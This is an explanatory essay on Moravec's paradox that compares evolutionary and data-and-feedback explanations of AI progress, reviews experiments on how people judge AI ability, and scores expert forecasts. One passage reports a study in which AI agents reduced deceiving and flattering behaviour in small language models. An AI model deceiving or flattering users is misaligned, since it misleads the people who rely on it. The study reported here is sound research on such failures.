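The breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs and made far fewer mistakes than its rivals in a contest to name what was in a picture. Larger networks matched a trained person on the same test about three years later. Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox but no longer do. In his account, researchers had worked out most of the ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, and mainly lacked fast graphics processors.

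Image recognition also came first in computation. AlexNet trained for less than six days on two graphics cards, each capable of about 1.6 trillion operations per second:

2 × 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 6 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B used more than 20 million times as much computation as AlexNet. The networks that matched people at naming objects were bigger than AlexNet, but not nearly big enough to close that gap. Naming objects was easier for machines than holding a conversation, whether we judge by dates, data or computation.

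Erdil could answer that naming objects is a small part of seeing. Animals use their eyes mainly to act, such as to judge a jump or follow prey through leaves, and machines are much worse at that. The labels were also words, which are recent in evolutionary terms. These are fair points about the contest, but they defend the evolutionary account only by redefining the skill after machines had mastered it. Moravec's 1976 list included seeing as a whole. If machines can master an ancient skill one part at a time, we need something other than its age to predict which part they will master first.

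### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the two explanations for five skills:

| Skill | When evolution predicts success | Data and feedback | What machines have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | First, since it is new | Endless games with a clear winner | Beat the champion in 1997 |
| Recognising images | After language | Millions of labelled photographs | Matched people in the mid-2010s |
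| Language | After chess | Trillions of words, each a test of the last guess | Fluent by 2022 |
| Running | Last, since it is the oldest way of moving here | Endless simulated practice, and falls are easy to detect | Beat human records in 2026 |
| Using hands | After language | Few recordings and slow feedback | Still behind a child |

The evolutionary explanation and the one based on data and feedback both correctly predict the results for chess and language, and both predict that machines will learn to use their hands after they learn language. They make different predictions about recognizing images and running, and the explanation based on data and feedback predicted those results better. Both skills are ancient, but engineers had plenty of examples or practice for them, and machines mastered them before they could use their hands.

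The data explanation has weaknesses too. Deep Blue beat Kasparov because the rules let it calculate what would follow from each move, not because it had learned from millions of games, so the explanation covers chess only if we count exact rules as a kind of feedback. Data also isn't enough without computing power. The web was already full of text in the 2000s, but chatbots became fluent only when companies could afford to train enormous networks on it. And people worked out this explanation after seeing most of the results, just as Erdil did with his. Nobody can yet predict how many hours of recordings a robot would need to learn to use its hands.

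For hands, the two explanations may be compatible. Physical Intelligence argues that people are so well adapted to handling objects that they do it without knowing how. If so, evolution also explains why the web lacks instructions for it. Chess players, by contrast, have to study, and they have written down their games for centuries. In that case, the slow progress of robot hands would support both explanations and couldn't help us choose between them.

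Seeing is just as unconscious, but people leave a better record of it. When someone posts a photograph with the caption "our cat", they record what they saw. A network trained on millions of such pairs can develop its own method for getting from the picture to the word. A photograph of a clean pan is less useful for teaching a robot to clean one, because it doesn't show how the hand moved or how hard it pressed. An unconscious skill is therefore hard to learn from the web only if people leave no record of its results that a machine can learn from.

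New skills with poor feedback would be the opposite test, since machines should master them early if evolution explains the reversal. Driving is one candidate, because people have driven cars for little more than a century. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and that people are only now noticing their arrival. METR estimated in 2025 that the distance Tesla's system could drive without trouble had doubled only about every 20 months, while horizons in software and mathematics doubled every two to six months. Mistakes on the road are rare and dangerous, so a car gets little of the feedback it needs most. But driving also relies on ancient skills such as judging distance and speed, so a defender of Erdil could argue that evolution explains the slow progress too. Legal argument would be a cleaner test, because a machine can do it entirely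 in text.

Evolution is better at explaining why people need so little practice. A six-year-old has been awake for about 26,000 hours. GEN-1's recordings are nearly 20 times as long, yet the child can do far more with its hands. The child must have inherited either a better way of learning or more of the skill to begin with.

The explanations differ most in what they predict if companies close the data gap. If robots are behind mainly because they lack examples, they should catch up quickly once companies have recorded enough, as computers did at recognizing photographs. If they are behind because the brain has much better methods for controlling hands, more recordings should help less and less until engineers find better methods.

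## Experiments on how people judge what AI can do

Most people know little about how companies train AI systems, but they have a fair idea of which tasks are hard for people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people predict what AI can do by assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. They call this human projection.

### How one mistake changes an estimate

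In their model, people imagine that whoever attempts a task, human or AI, has a single level of ability. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. To judge how difficult the task is for an AI, people go partly by how difficult it is for humans:

assumed difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and someone with a λ of 1 judges how hard a task is for AI entirely by how hard it is for humans. The less people know about an AI system, the higher their λ should be, because they have little other information to use.

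For example, suppose a user thinks a new AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects these success rates:

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Weak system | 75% | 40% | 10% |

If the system fails an easy task, Bayes' rule gives

chance that it is strong = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.17

The user should then expect it to succeed at a medium task 0.17 × 80% + 0.83 × 40% = 47% of the time. The other possible results give:

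| What the user sees | Chance that the system is strong | Expected success at a medium task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% |
| It fails an easy task | 17% | 47% |
| It fails a hard task | 31% | 52% |
| It passes an easy task | 56% | 62% |
| It passes a hard task | 86% | 74% |

This reasoning is good if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the system. But a strong system might succeed at 80% of tasks and a weak one at 40%, however hard the tasks are for people. If a system is equally likely to be strong or weak, one failure at any task lowers the chance that it is strong from 50% to 25%, and one success raises it to 67%. A user who assumes that the system's difficulties match those of people will be too impressed by a success at a hard task and too discouraged by a mistake at an easy one.

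People also use the difficulty of a task to judge what other people can do. Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, told 224 Americans whether an imaginary person had solved a sum within 30 seconds, and asked whether that person would solve 14 others. The predictions were fairly accurate. A Bayesian model with one ability and one scale of difficulty accounted for 89% of the variation in the average predictions. So people who expect AI to find the same things hard as people do are applying a method that works well for judging people.

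### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics results

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. On average, people answered 67% correctly and ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82%. ChatGPT's results were unrelated to how difficult the problems were for people.

They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got each one right. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, the predictions fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65). Accurate predictions for ChatGPT would not have changed with the share of people who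 failed (a slope of zero).

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was almost exactly its actual success rate. But they misjudged which problems it would get wrong, giving it a chance of about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and current models would presumably get nearly all of these problems right. But the finding is about people, and testing it required only an AI whose results didn't match how hard people find the problems.

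The slope for ChatGPT is half the slope for a person, which could mean that participants projected only partly. It could also be because they thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than people are, since someone who expects nearly perfect results has less room to distinguish between problems. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for a person was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have judged ChatGPT much as they would judge a person who is very good at mathematics. They had also just tried each problem themselves, which must have drawn their attention to how hard it was. Someone who only reads an AI's answers may think about difficulty less.

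In another part of the experiment, participants saw ChatGPT pass or fail one problem and then revised their prediction for a different, hard one. As in the worked example, a success raised the prediction more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy. Raux said in an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025) that people overreact to both successes on hard problems and failures on easy ones. Difficulty made more difference after a success. The slopes imply that passing a hard problem raised the prediction about 13 percentage points more than passing an easy one, while failing an easy problem lowered it only about 5 points more than failing a hard one.

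### Handing work to an AI

Projection can also lead people to give an AI work that a person would do better. Someone who projects fully assumes that an AI has a single level of ability, so if it beats people at hard problems, it should beat them at easy ones too. They will therefore use it for everything or for nothing.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested how 117 people judged an AI's ability to solve two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice decisions, each time giving a problem to the AI or to a random person and then seeing the result. Finally, they chose who should attempt ten easy and ten hard problems. Using people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones gives 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 expected successes, compared with 13.2 for using only the AI and 10.1 for using only people.

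About half of the participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI to the others as a "black box". With Morgan, 34% of participants used the AI for everything, compared with 15% with the black box. Participants were less likely to make the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

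The 34% and 15% are only about 20 and 9 people. In an earlier round with 309 participants, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but the share who made the best choice was no higher. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants hadn't realised which problems were hard for people, and so labelled the sets as grade-school and high-school level in the second round. The black box also made people expect less of the AI in general, which explains only part of the difference in over-adoption.

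### A chatbot for parents

Dreyfuss and Raux ran another experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on brands of baby food. Other parents rated both answers equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to mistake the question for one about installing a car seat than for one about baby food.

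The 905 participants, all parents or expecting a child, read three good answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable mistakes for half of them and strange mistakes for the other half. The strange mistakes lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and lowered trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, about 6 of the people who had seen strange mistakes (1.3%) had used Dewey, compared with about 15 of the others (3.3%).

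In this experiment, people assumed that Dewey shared their sense of which answers are similar, rather than their sense of which tasks are hard. The experiment shows that strange mistakes put parents off, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to react this way. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, but we can't tell from that whether a strange mistake is a worse sign than an understandable one. To find out, researchers would have to compare many chatbots that make different kinds of mistakes.

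### Mistakes on easy diagrams

An earlier experiment also found that people judge programs more harshly for mistakes on easy tasks. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), people judged three programs that classified sentences, each of which got 8 out of 30 wrong. They thought the program that failed on easy sentences was less accurate than the ones that failed on difficult or impossible sentences. But they may have missed some of the mistakes on difficult sentences, since they tended to agree with the program when they were unsure.

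In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) also expected mistakes on easy tasks to put people off using an AI tool more than mistakes on hard ones, but they didn't find a significant difference. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for a success.

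The average bid was $0.27 after one mistake, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after mistakes on easy diagrams and $0.25 after mistakes on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

This conflicts with Dreyfuss and Raux less than it seems, because the bids were a rough measure. Someone who cares only about expected winnings should bid $0.50 times the chance of success, which is $0.45 for a tool that works 90% of the time and $0.25 for one that works half the time. That is a difference of $0.20, but the actual bids differed by only $0.06. Participants had to write the descriptions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

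In the mathematics experiment, failing an easy problem lowered people's estimates of ChatGPT's performance by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. That difference would lower a bid by 2.5 cents, or by less than one cent if people again adjusted their bids by only a third as much as they should. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a difference of about five cents. Their result is therefore evidence against a large effect on what people will pay, but not against one as small as Dreyfuss and Raux found for failures.

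The diagrams also varied less in difficulty than the mathematics problems. They had three to seven boxes, and most adults could presumably draw any of them, whereas more than three-quarters of people failed the hard mathematics problems.

Participants' beliefs may have changed even though their bids didn't. In a questionnaire, their opinions of how much AI helps them fell more after easy mistakes than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five easy mistakes than after five hard ones, but the other participants didn't. Perhaps those others already knew that AI can fail at simple things, such as counting the letters in a word. If so, projection may fade as people get to know AI. But the difference in bids comes from an exploratory analysis with dozens of comparisons, so it needs a new test.

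Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of mistakes if it is easy to learn. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can't talk, yet people rely on them without hesitation. In the diagram experiment, all the mistakes were at one end of the range, so the pattern was easy to spot. Parents who saw Dewey's strange mistakes had no such pattern to learn. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that an AI can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

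### From one kind of task to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied whether people who see an AI succeed at one subject expect more of it in another, which Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiments can't show. Their paper, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, used questions from 79 tasks, on subjects from law to mathematics. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it.

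Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 responses and trained a program to predict when people would change their estimates of what an AI model can do. The program predicted a change 46% of the time after the model gave a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer about a television comedy would hardly affect how well people expect the model to do arithmetic.

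People seem to think an AI has separate abilities for different subjects. Dreyfuss and Raux accept this, and suggest that people see ability in mathematics as closely tied to ability in physics but not to ability in literature. But an AI's success in one subject can still mislead people about its ability in a related one. When Meta's Llama-2 correctly worked out a quantity in economics, people became more confident that it could do plain arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

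Vafa and colleagues combined their predictions of people's beliefs with the results of eight language models. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best if users relied on a model when they were at least 50% sure its answer was right. It matched them worst, though only narrowly, if users had to be 99% sure, because its right answers had made people too confident about other questions.

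In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that people did carry beliefs about an AI from one kind of task to another. Their 240 participants used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. These participants may have carried over more than Vafa's because they had watched the same system many times, while Vafa's saw a single answer from an unnamed model.

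Within each task, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. This is compatible with overreacting to easy mistakes, because someone can learn too little from mistakes in general and still exaggerate the difference between easy and hard ones.

People also don't treat an AI entirely like a person. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 participants identical runs of successful and failed predictions and attributed them to an AI, a person or a random device. Participants responded most strongly to a record of success when they thought a person had made the predictions.

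These experiments tested how people judge existing systems doing work on a screen, mostly one kind of work at a time. None had people compare chess, language and movement. Projection could explain why someone would expect a machine that plays chess well to talk and walk too. A person who thinks chess is the hardest of the three might infer that the machine has great ability and can easily do the other two. But the results of Vafa and colleagues suggest that people may see chess and walking as unrelated and draw no conclusion from one about the other.

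To test whether people judge machines by what humans find hard, researchers could tell them that a new machine can play chess, use language or move well, and ask how likely it is to manage the other two. If people do judge this way, learning that the machine plays chess should raise their expectations of its movement more than learning that it moves well raises their expectations of its chess. The machine would have to be unfamiliar, because most people already know that a chess computer can't walk.

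## What the ranking did to forecasts

Since the 1950s, forecasters have used chess to judge how close machines are to human intelligence. Someone who thinks chess is the hardest thing a mind can do may expect a machine that masters it to do everything else soon. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments reasoned similarly when they judged ChatGPT by what people find hard.

### Chess as the summit

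In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, none of which involved seeing or moving. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), they expected a computer to become world chess champion, to discover and prove an important new theorem, and to write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. After that, they expected machines to handle an ever wider range of problems until they matched the human mind.

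Simon and Newell distinguished well-structured problems, which a known procedure can solve, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy. Executives mostly face ill-structured problems. Simon and Newell thought computers could learn to solve these as people do, with rules of thumb that show where to look for an answer. They treated chess as a step towards everything else because, if such rules could win at chess, they might work for sick-leave policies too. They admitted in their lecture that there were still very few successful examples.

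When Simon's ten-year forecast ran out in 1967, Mac Hack was winning tournament games against amateurs. Beating the world champion took another thirty years. Simon had helped design a program that imitated a grandmaster's thinking, and in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a 1996 New York Times story carried by The Spokesman-Review, he explained that he hadn't foreseen that brute force would work. His mistake about the method was more serious than his mistake about the date, because a program that chose moves the way people do might have helped with other problems, while one that examined 200 million positions per second was no use for drafting a policy.

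Simon defended the predictions in a 1998 email to the computer scientist William Rapaport, published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also linked chess to general intelligence, but he made the opposite forecast. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculated that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. A program that good, he thought, would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov in 1996, which Deep Blue lost despite winning the first game, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he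 considered the prediction thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue chose superb moves, but it couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess that year. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told the New York Times. He compared Deep Blue to a machine that flies without flapping its wings, and now considered music and literature the higher achievements. Programs then learned to translate and to write poetry. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 interview with Kim, he said he had once expected it to take hundreds of years for machines to come anywhere near the human mind, and that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard. A few years earlier, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had energetically criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models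 that preceded ChatGPT.

Hofstadter had been wrong to think that chess required the ability to talk about poetry. It was also wrong to think that a good talker must be able to play chess, since by the time of the interview chatbots could discuss poetry at length but still made illegal chess moves.

Experts could misjudge progress in chess even over short periods. In 1996, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students that computers wouldn't challenge the best players for many years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov the following May, as McDermott ruefully acknowledged in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). The belief that chess is very hard might explain why Hofstadter and McDermott were too pessimistic, but it can't explain why Simon was thirty years too optimistic. Simon and Hofstadter made the same mistake about what else a champion chess program would be able to do.

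### What AI researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of a much larger group of experts about many more tasks. The survey went out in mid-2016 to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Between 24 and 52 respondents gave dates for each of 32 milestones. The table shows the dates by which respondents, taken together, thought five of these milestones had a 50% chance of being reached.

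| Milestone | Forecast | By December 2026 | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Not yet | At least 4 years too early |
| Write a school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Done by about 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 2028 | Done in effect in 2026 | About 2 years too late |
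| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Done | At least 24 years too late |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals, without help | 2059 | Partly done | Probably decades too late |

Robots can fold T-shirts, but nobody has shown one keeping up with a shop employee at folding all kinds of clothes. No robot has run the exact race described, but the robot that won the Beijing half marathon ran at a pace that would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run that distance.

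The evidence for mathematics comes from problems harder than those in the Putnam. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025 had been about 5%. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The survey's last milestone also requires a machine to routinely think of the theorems itself. The proof meets only part of that milestone because Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis.

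The biggest errors are what we'd expect if the researchers judged machines by what people find hard. They expected machines to master folding laundry, which almost anyone can do, first of the five tasks and mathematical research last. Laundry is now the only one of the five on which machines have clearly fallen short, while progress in mathematics came decades earlier than the researchers expected.

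The race doesn't fit Erdil's ranking. It's a movement task, so it should have come later than the researchers expected, but it came earlier. They may have forecast it six years after laundry because the robot had to beat the world's fastest runners, whereas a robot folding clothes only had to match an ordinary employee. Leaving laundry aside, they got the order roughly right. The essay came first, the race and the Putnam followed, and the research milestone hasn't been reached yet.

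Five milestones out of 32 are a small sample, and other forecasts did well. The researchers expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020. By then, according to Conversable Economist, programs had recently beaten a table of five top players.

The survey's answers about jobs followed the perceived ranking more closely. The researchers expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, shop assistants by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. For their own job, AI researcher, the typical answer ranged from 2096 among those who had studied in Europe to 2140 among those who had studied in North America. They thought it would take far longer to automate than surgery, which depends on skilled hands. But they may just have known more about their own work than about a surgeon's.

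Nobody asked the respondents for their reasons, so we can't be sure that the perceived ranking caused these errors. They may instead have seen early demonstrations of robots folding towels and expected steady improvement. In 2016 computers were also bad at proving new theorems, and a researcher who extrapolated from that alone would also have given a late date.

### How the forecasts moved by 2023

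In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, 2,778 researchers answered a survey similar to the 2016 one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the two. The forecast dates were later than in 2016 for truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons, but earlier for AI researchers. Experts had therefore moved towards Erdil's order before he published it, presumably because language models had improved faster than robots.

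The researchers surveyed in 2023 still expected too little of AI in mathematics. A chart of their forecasts places the Putnam competition among the tasks expected by about the mid-2030s, roughly 15 years sooner than in the 2016 survey. They still expected publishable theorems to come later than that, along with wiring a house. Yet they again thought folding laundry would be feasible within ten years.

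The 2023 survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. A task nobody has worked on could therefore be feasible without any machine having done it. That possibility does little to excuse the laundry forecast, because several well-funded companies have been trying to make robots fold clothes.

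The dates also depended heavily on the wording of the questions. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation until 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. On the question about every task, respondents who had to name a year gave one 17 years away, while the answers of those who had to give the chance for particular years implied 34 years. We therefore shouldn't read much into errors of two or three years, such as those for the race and the essay. The error for the Putnam is much too large for wording to explain, since even half of the 34 years forecast for it in 2016 would have been too long.

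### Erdil's forecasts after two years

The experts of 2016 had expected machines to replace surgeons long before they replaced AI researchers. In December 2024, Erdil used his evolutionary argument to predict the reverse order, without giving dates. He expected the first tasks to be automated to include the abstract reasoning parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, along with software engineering and arts that don't need a body, such as writing novels and making digital images. He also expected AI to make senior managers much more productive, though he thought social and legal reasons would keep people in those jobs. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer because their work requires dexterity. He didn't include teachers and pharmacists in this group because their work, though done in person, doesn't require unusual skill with their hands.

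So far, the order has held up well. Progress in mathematics was faster than even optimists expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd recalled predicting a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The top score had reached 94% by September.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The extra speed, meaning the part above 1, therefore grew twelvefold:

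(4 − 1) / (1.25 − 1) = 12

According to the update, employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this can't explain the growth unless their bias grew as well. Other evidence doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote computer-checkable security proofs for 123 software libraries. Verifying the core of a single operating system, seL4, had once taken people 20 years of work in total.

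The forecast for scientific research has held up less well. Epoch AI, where Erdil used to work, tested six recent models on tasks from its own research (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. When people graded the models against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

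Two other results, both from August 2026, suggest why some parts of research are harder than others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues), AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deceiving or flattering the user. The agents could measure whether each change worked, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) instead asked models which of two research proposals was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

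Both tasks are recent in evolutionary terms, and people probably differ widely in how well they do them, so Erdil's argument gives no reason to expect the agents to succeed at one and fail at the other. The difference in feedback does give a reason, because an agent can test a method many times in a day, while it may take months to find out whether a research proposal is good. Erdil partly allowed for this by naming a lack of good data as the one obstacle to automating research, but he expected paid human examples and AI-generated data to overcome it.

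The forecasts about art and management are harder to check. Nobody has a test for novels as clear as a mathematical proof. The prediction about digital art was fairly safe, because image generators were already popular in 2024. For management, Erdil didn't say how large an increase in productivity would count as success.

A forecaster could also have produced much of Erdil's list without his theory. Programmers were already using AI assistants in 2024, and a week before Erdil published, OpenAI had announced o3, a model with unusually strong results in mathematics and programming. Someone who expected AI to keep improving fastest where it was already improving would have predicted early success in mathematics and software and slow progress in plumbing. Erdil's success therefore only slightly supports the evolutionary explanation.

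### Waymo and the work of driving

Driving is the most prominent job involving perception and movement that machines now do for paying customers. Erdil didn't mention drivers, but he expected any job that depends heavily on perception and sensorimotor skills to be hard to automate. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week. According to the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles.

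Waymo's service is still limited. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Long-distance trucks need freeways, so the 2016 survey's forecast of 2027 for truck drivers may be too early.

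Waymo's record counts against the simple rule that machines do office work before physical work. Its cars entered service while language models still couldn't meet Epoch's standard for research. But Waymo tested its cars on public roads for about a decade before it opened the service, so driving can't have been easy to automate. Driving also depends far more on sight than on dexterity. A driver turns a wheel and presses pedals, while a plumber reaches behind a sink and loosens a nut by feel. Waymo's success is therefore good evidence that machines can see well enough to act in traffic, but weak evidence about when robots will have skilled hands.

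### An index built on the theory

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's argument into scores for the whole American labour market. An exposure index ranks jobs by how easily AI could do them. Jacob Schaal, at the London School of Economics, started with more than 19,000 descriptions of tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of what workers do. Three language models gave each task a score of 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, with 2 meaning easiest to automate:

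- Performance variance is Schaal's version of performance spread, the gap in productivity between workers with the same training. A large gap scores 2.
- Data abundance is how many examples of the task exist in digital form.
- Tacit knowledge here means mainly what workers pick up through years on the job. A task that needs little of it scores 2.
- The algorithmic efficiency gap is the brain's advantage over neural networks, for instance in handling objects. A small advantage scores 2.

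Schaal averaged the four scores for each task and then averaged over all the tasks in a job, counting the job's core tasks twice:

exposure = sum of (weight × average score) / sum of weights

For example, suppose a job has one core task that scores 2, 2, 1 and 2, and one minor task that scores 0, 0, 1 and 0. The averages are 1.75 and 0.25, so the exposure is (2 × 1.75 + 1 × 0.25) / 3 = 1.25 out of 2.

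Management, science and technical jobs ranked as most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as least exposed. Graphic designers were near the top, and power line repairers were near the bottom. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed.

Schaal supports the index by comparing it with an earlier one by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), for which people and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The correlation of 0.72 between the two shows that the results don't depend much on the exact instructions. But both indices rely on language models reading the same list of tasks, so they may share the same mistakes. Schaal's index also correlates negatively with three indices from before the era of large language models, which should count against its scores if agreement with the earlier index counts in their favor. We can only settle which index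 is right by finding out which jobs AI takes over.

Schaal also cites the match between the most exposed jobs and Erdil's predictions as support for the index, but his instructions to the models made this match likely. He told them that a large gap between workers suggests that evolution hasn't optimised people for a task, and that such a task may be easier to automate. He also gave repairing plumbing as an example of a task that should score 0 for the brain's advantage, and debugging software as one that should score 2 for data. Models that follow these instructions will rank plumbing low and programming high whether or not the theory is true. Schaal acknowledges that the examples may have influenced the scores, but he thinks the agreement is too broad for them to explain.

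The models also weren't given any measurements of how much workers' performance varies, so the index relies on their guesses from task descriptions. Some of these guesses seem to be based on the job title. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three models, rated almost every kind of technician as highly exposed, including both pharmacy and forest technicians.

The index could still be useful, because Schaal published his scores in October 2025 and they can't be adjusted to fit later events. In a few years, researchers could check whether AI had taken over the high-scoring tasks first. They should also check whether performance variance improves the forecast once they account for data abundance. If it doesn't, the part of the index that comes from evolution adds nothing to the forecast. Schaal leaves such tests to future work.

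### Alarm about reasoning and false comfort about robots

Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that planning around the paradox has led AI researchers and technology leaders to two opposite mistakes. Because they think reasoning is easy for machines, they expect AI to be superhuman soon at science or running a government. They may then favour extreme policies, such as funding AI science at the expense of human scientists. They also think movement is hard for machines, so they assume nobody needs to worry yet about robots taking jobs or causing harm.

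Epoch's test supports his doubts about reasoning. AI has succeeded in mathematics mostly on problems that are closed in his sense, like chess, because a computer can check a proof. The same models did worse at ordinary research for an employer. He suspects that the limits of human medical knowledge may hold AI back in medicine, and better reasoning alone wouldn't change that.

Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Company leaders, whom Narayanan accuses of hype, had been only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who dismissed predictions of rapid progress in reasoning as alarmism would have been badly wrong about mathematics and software.

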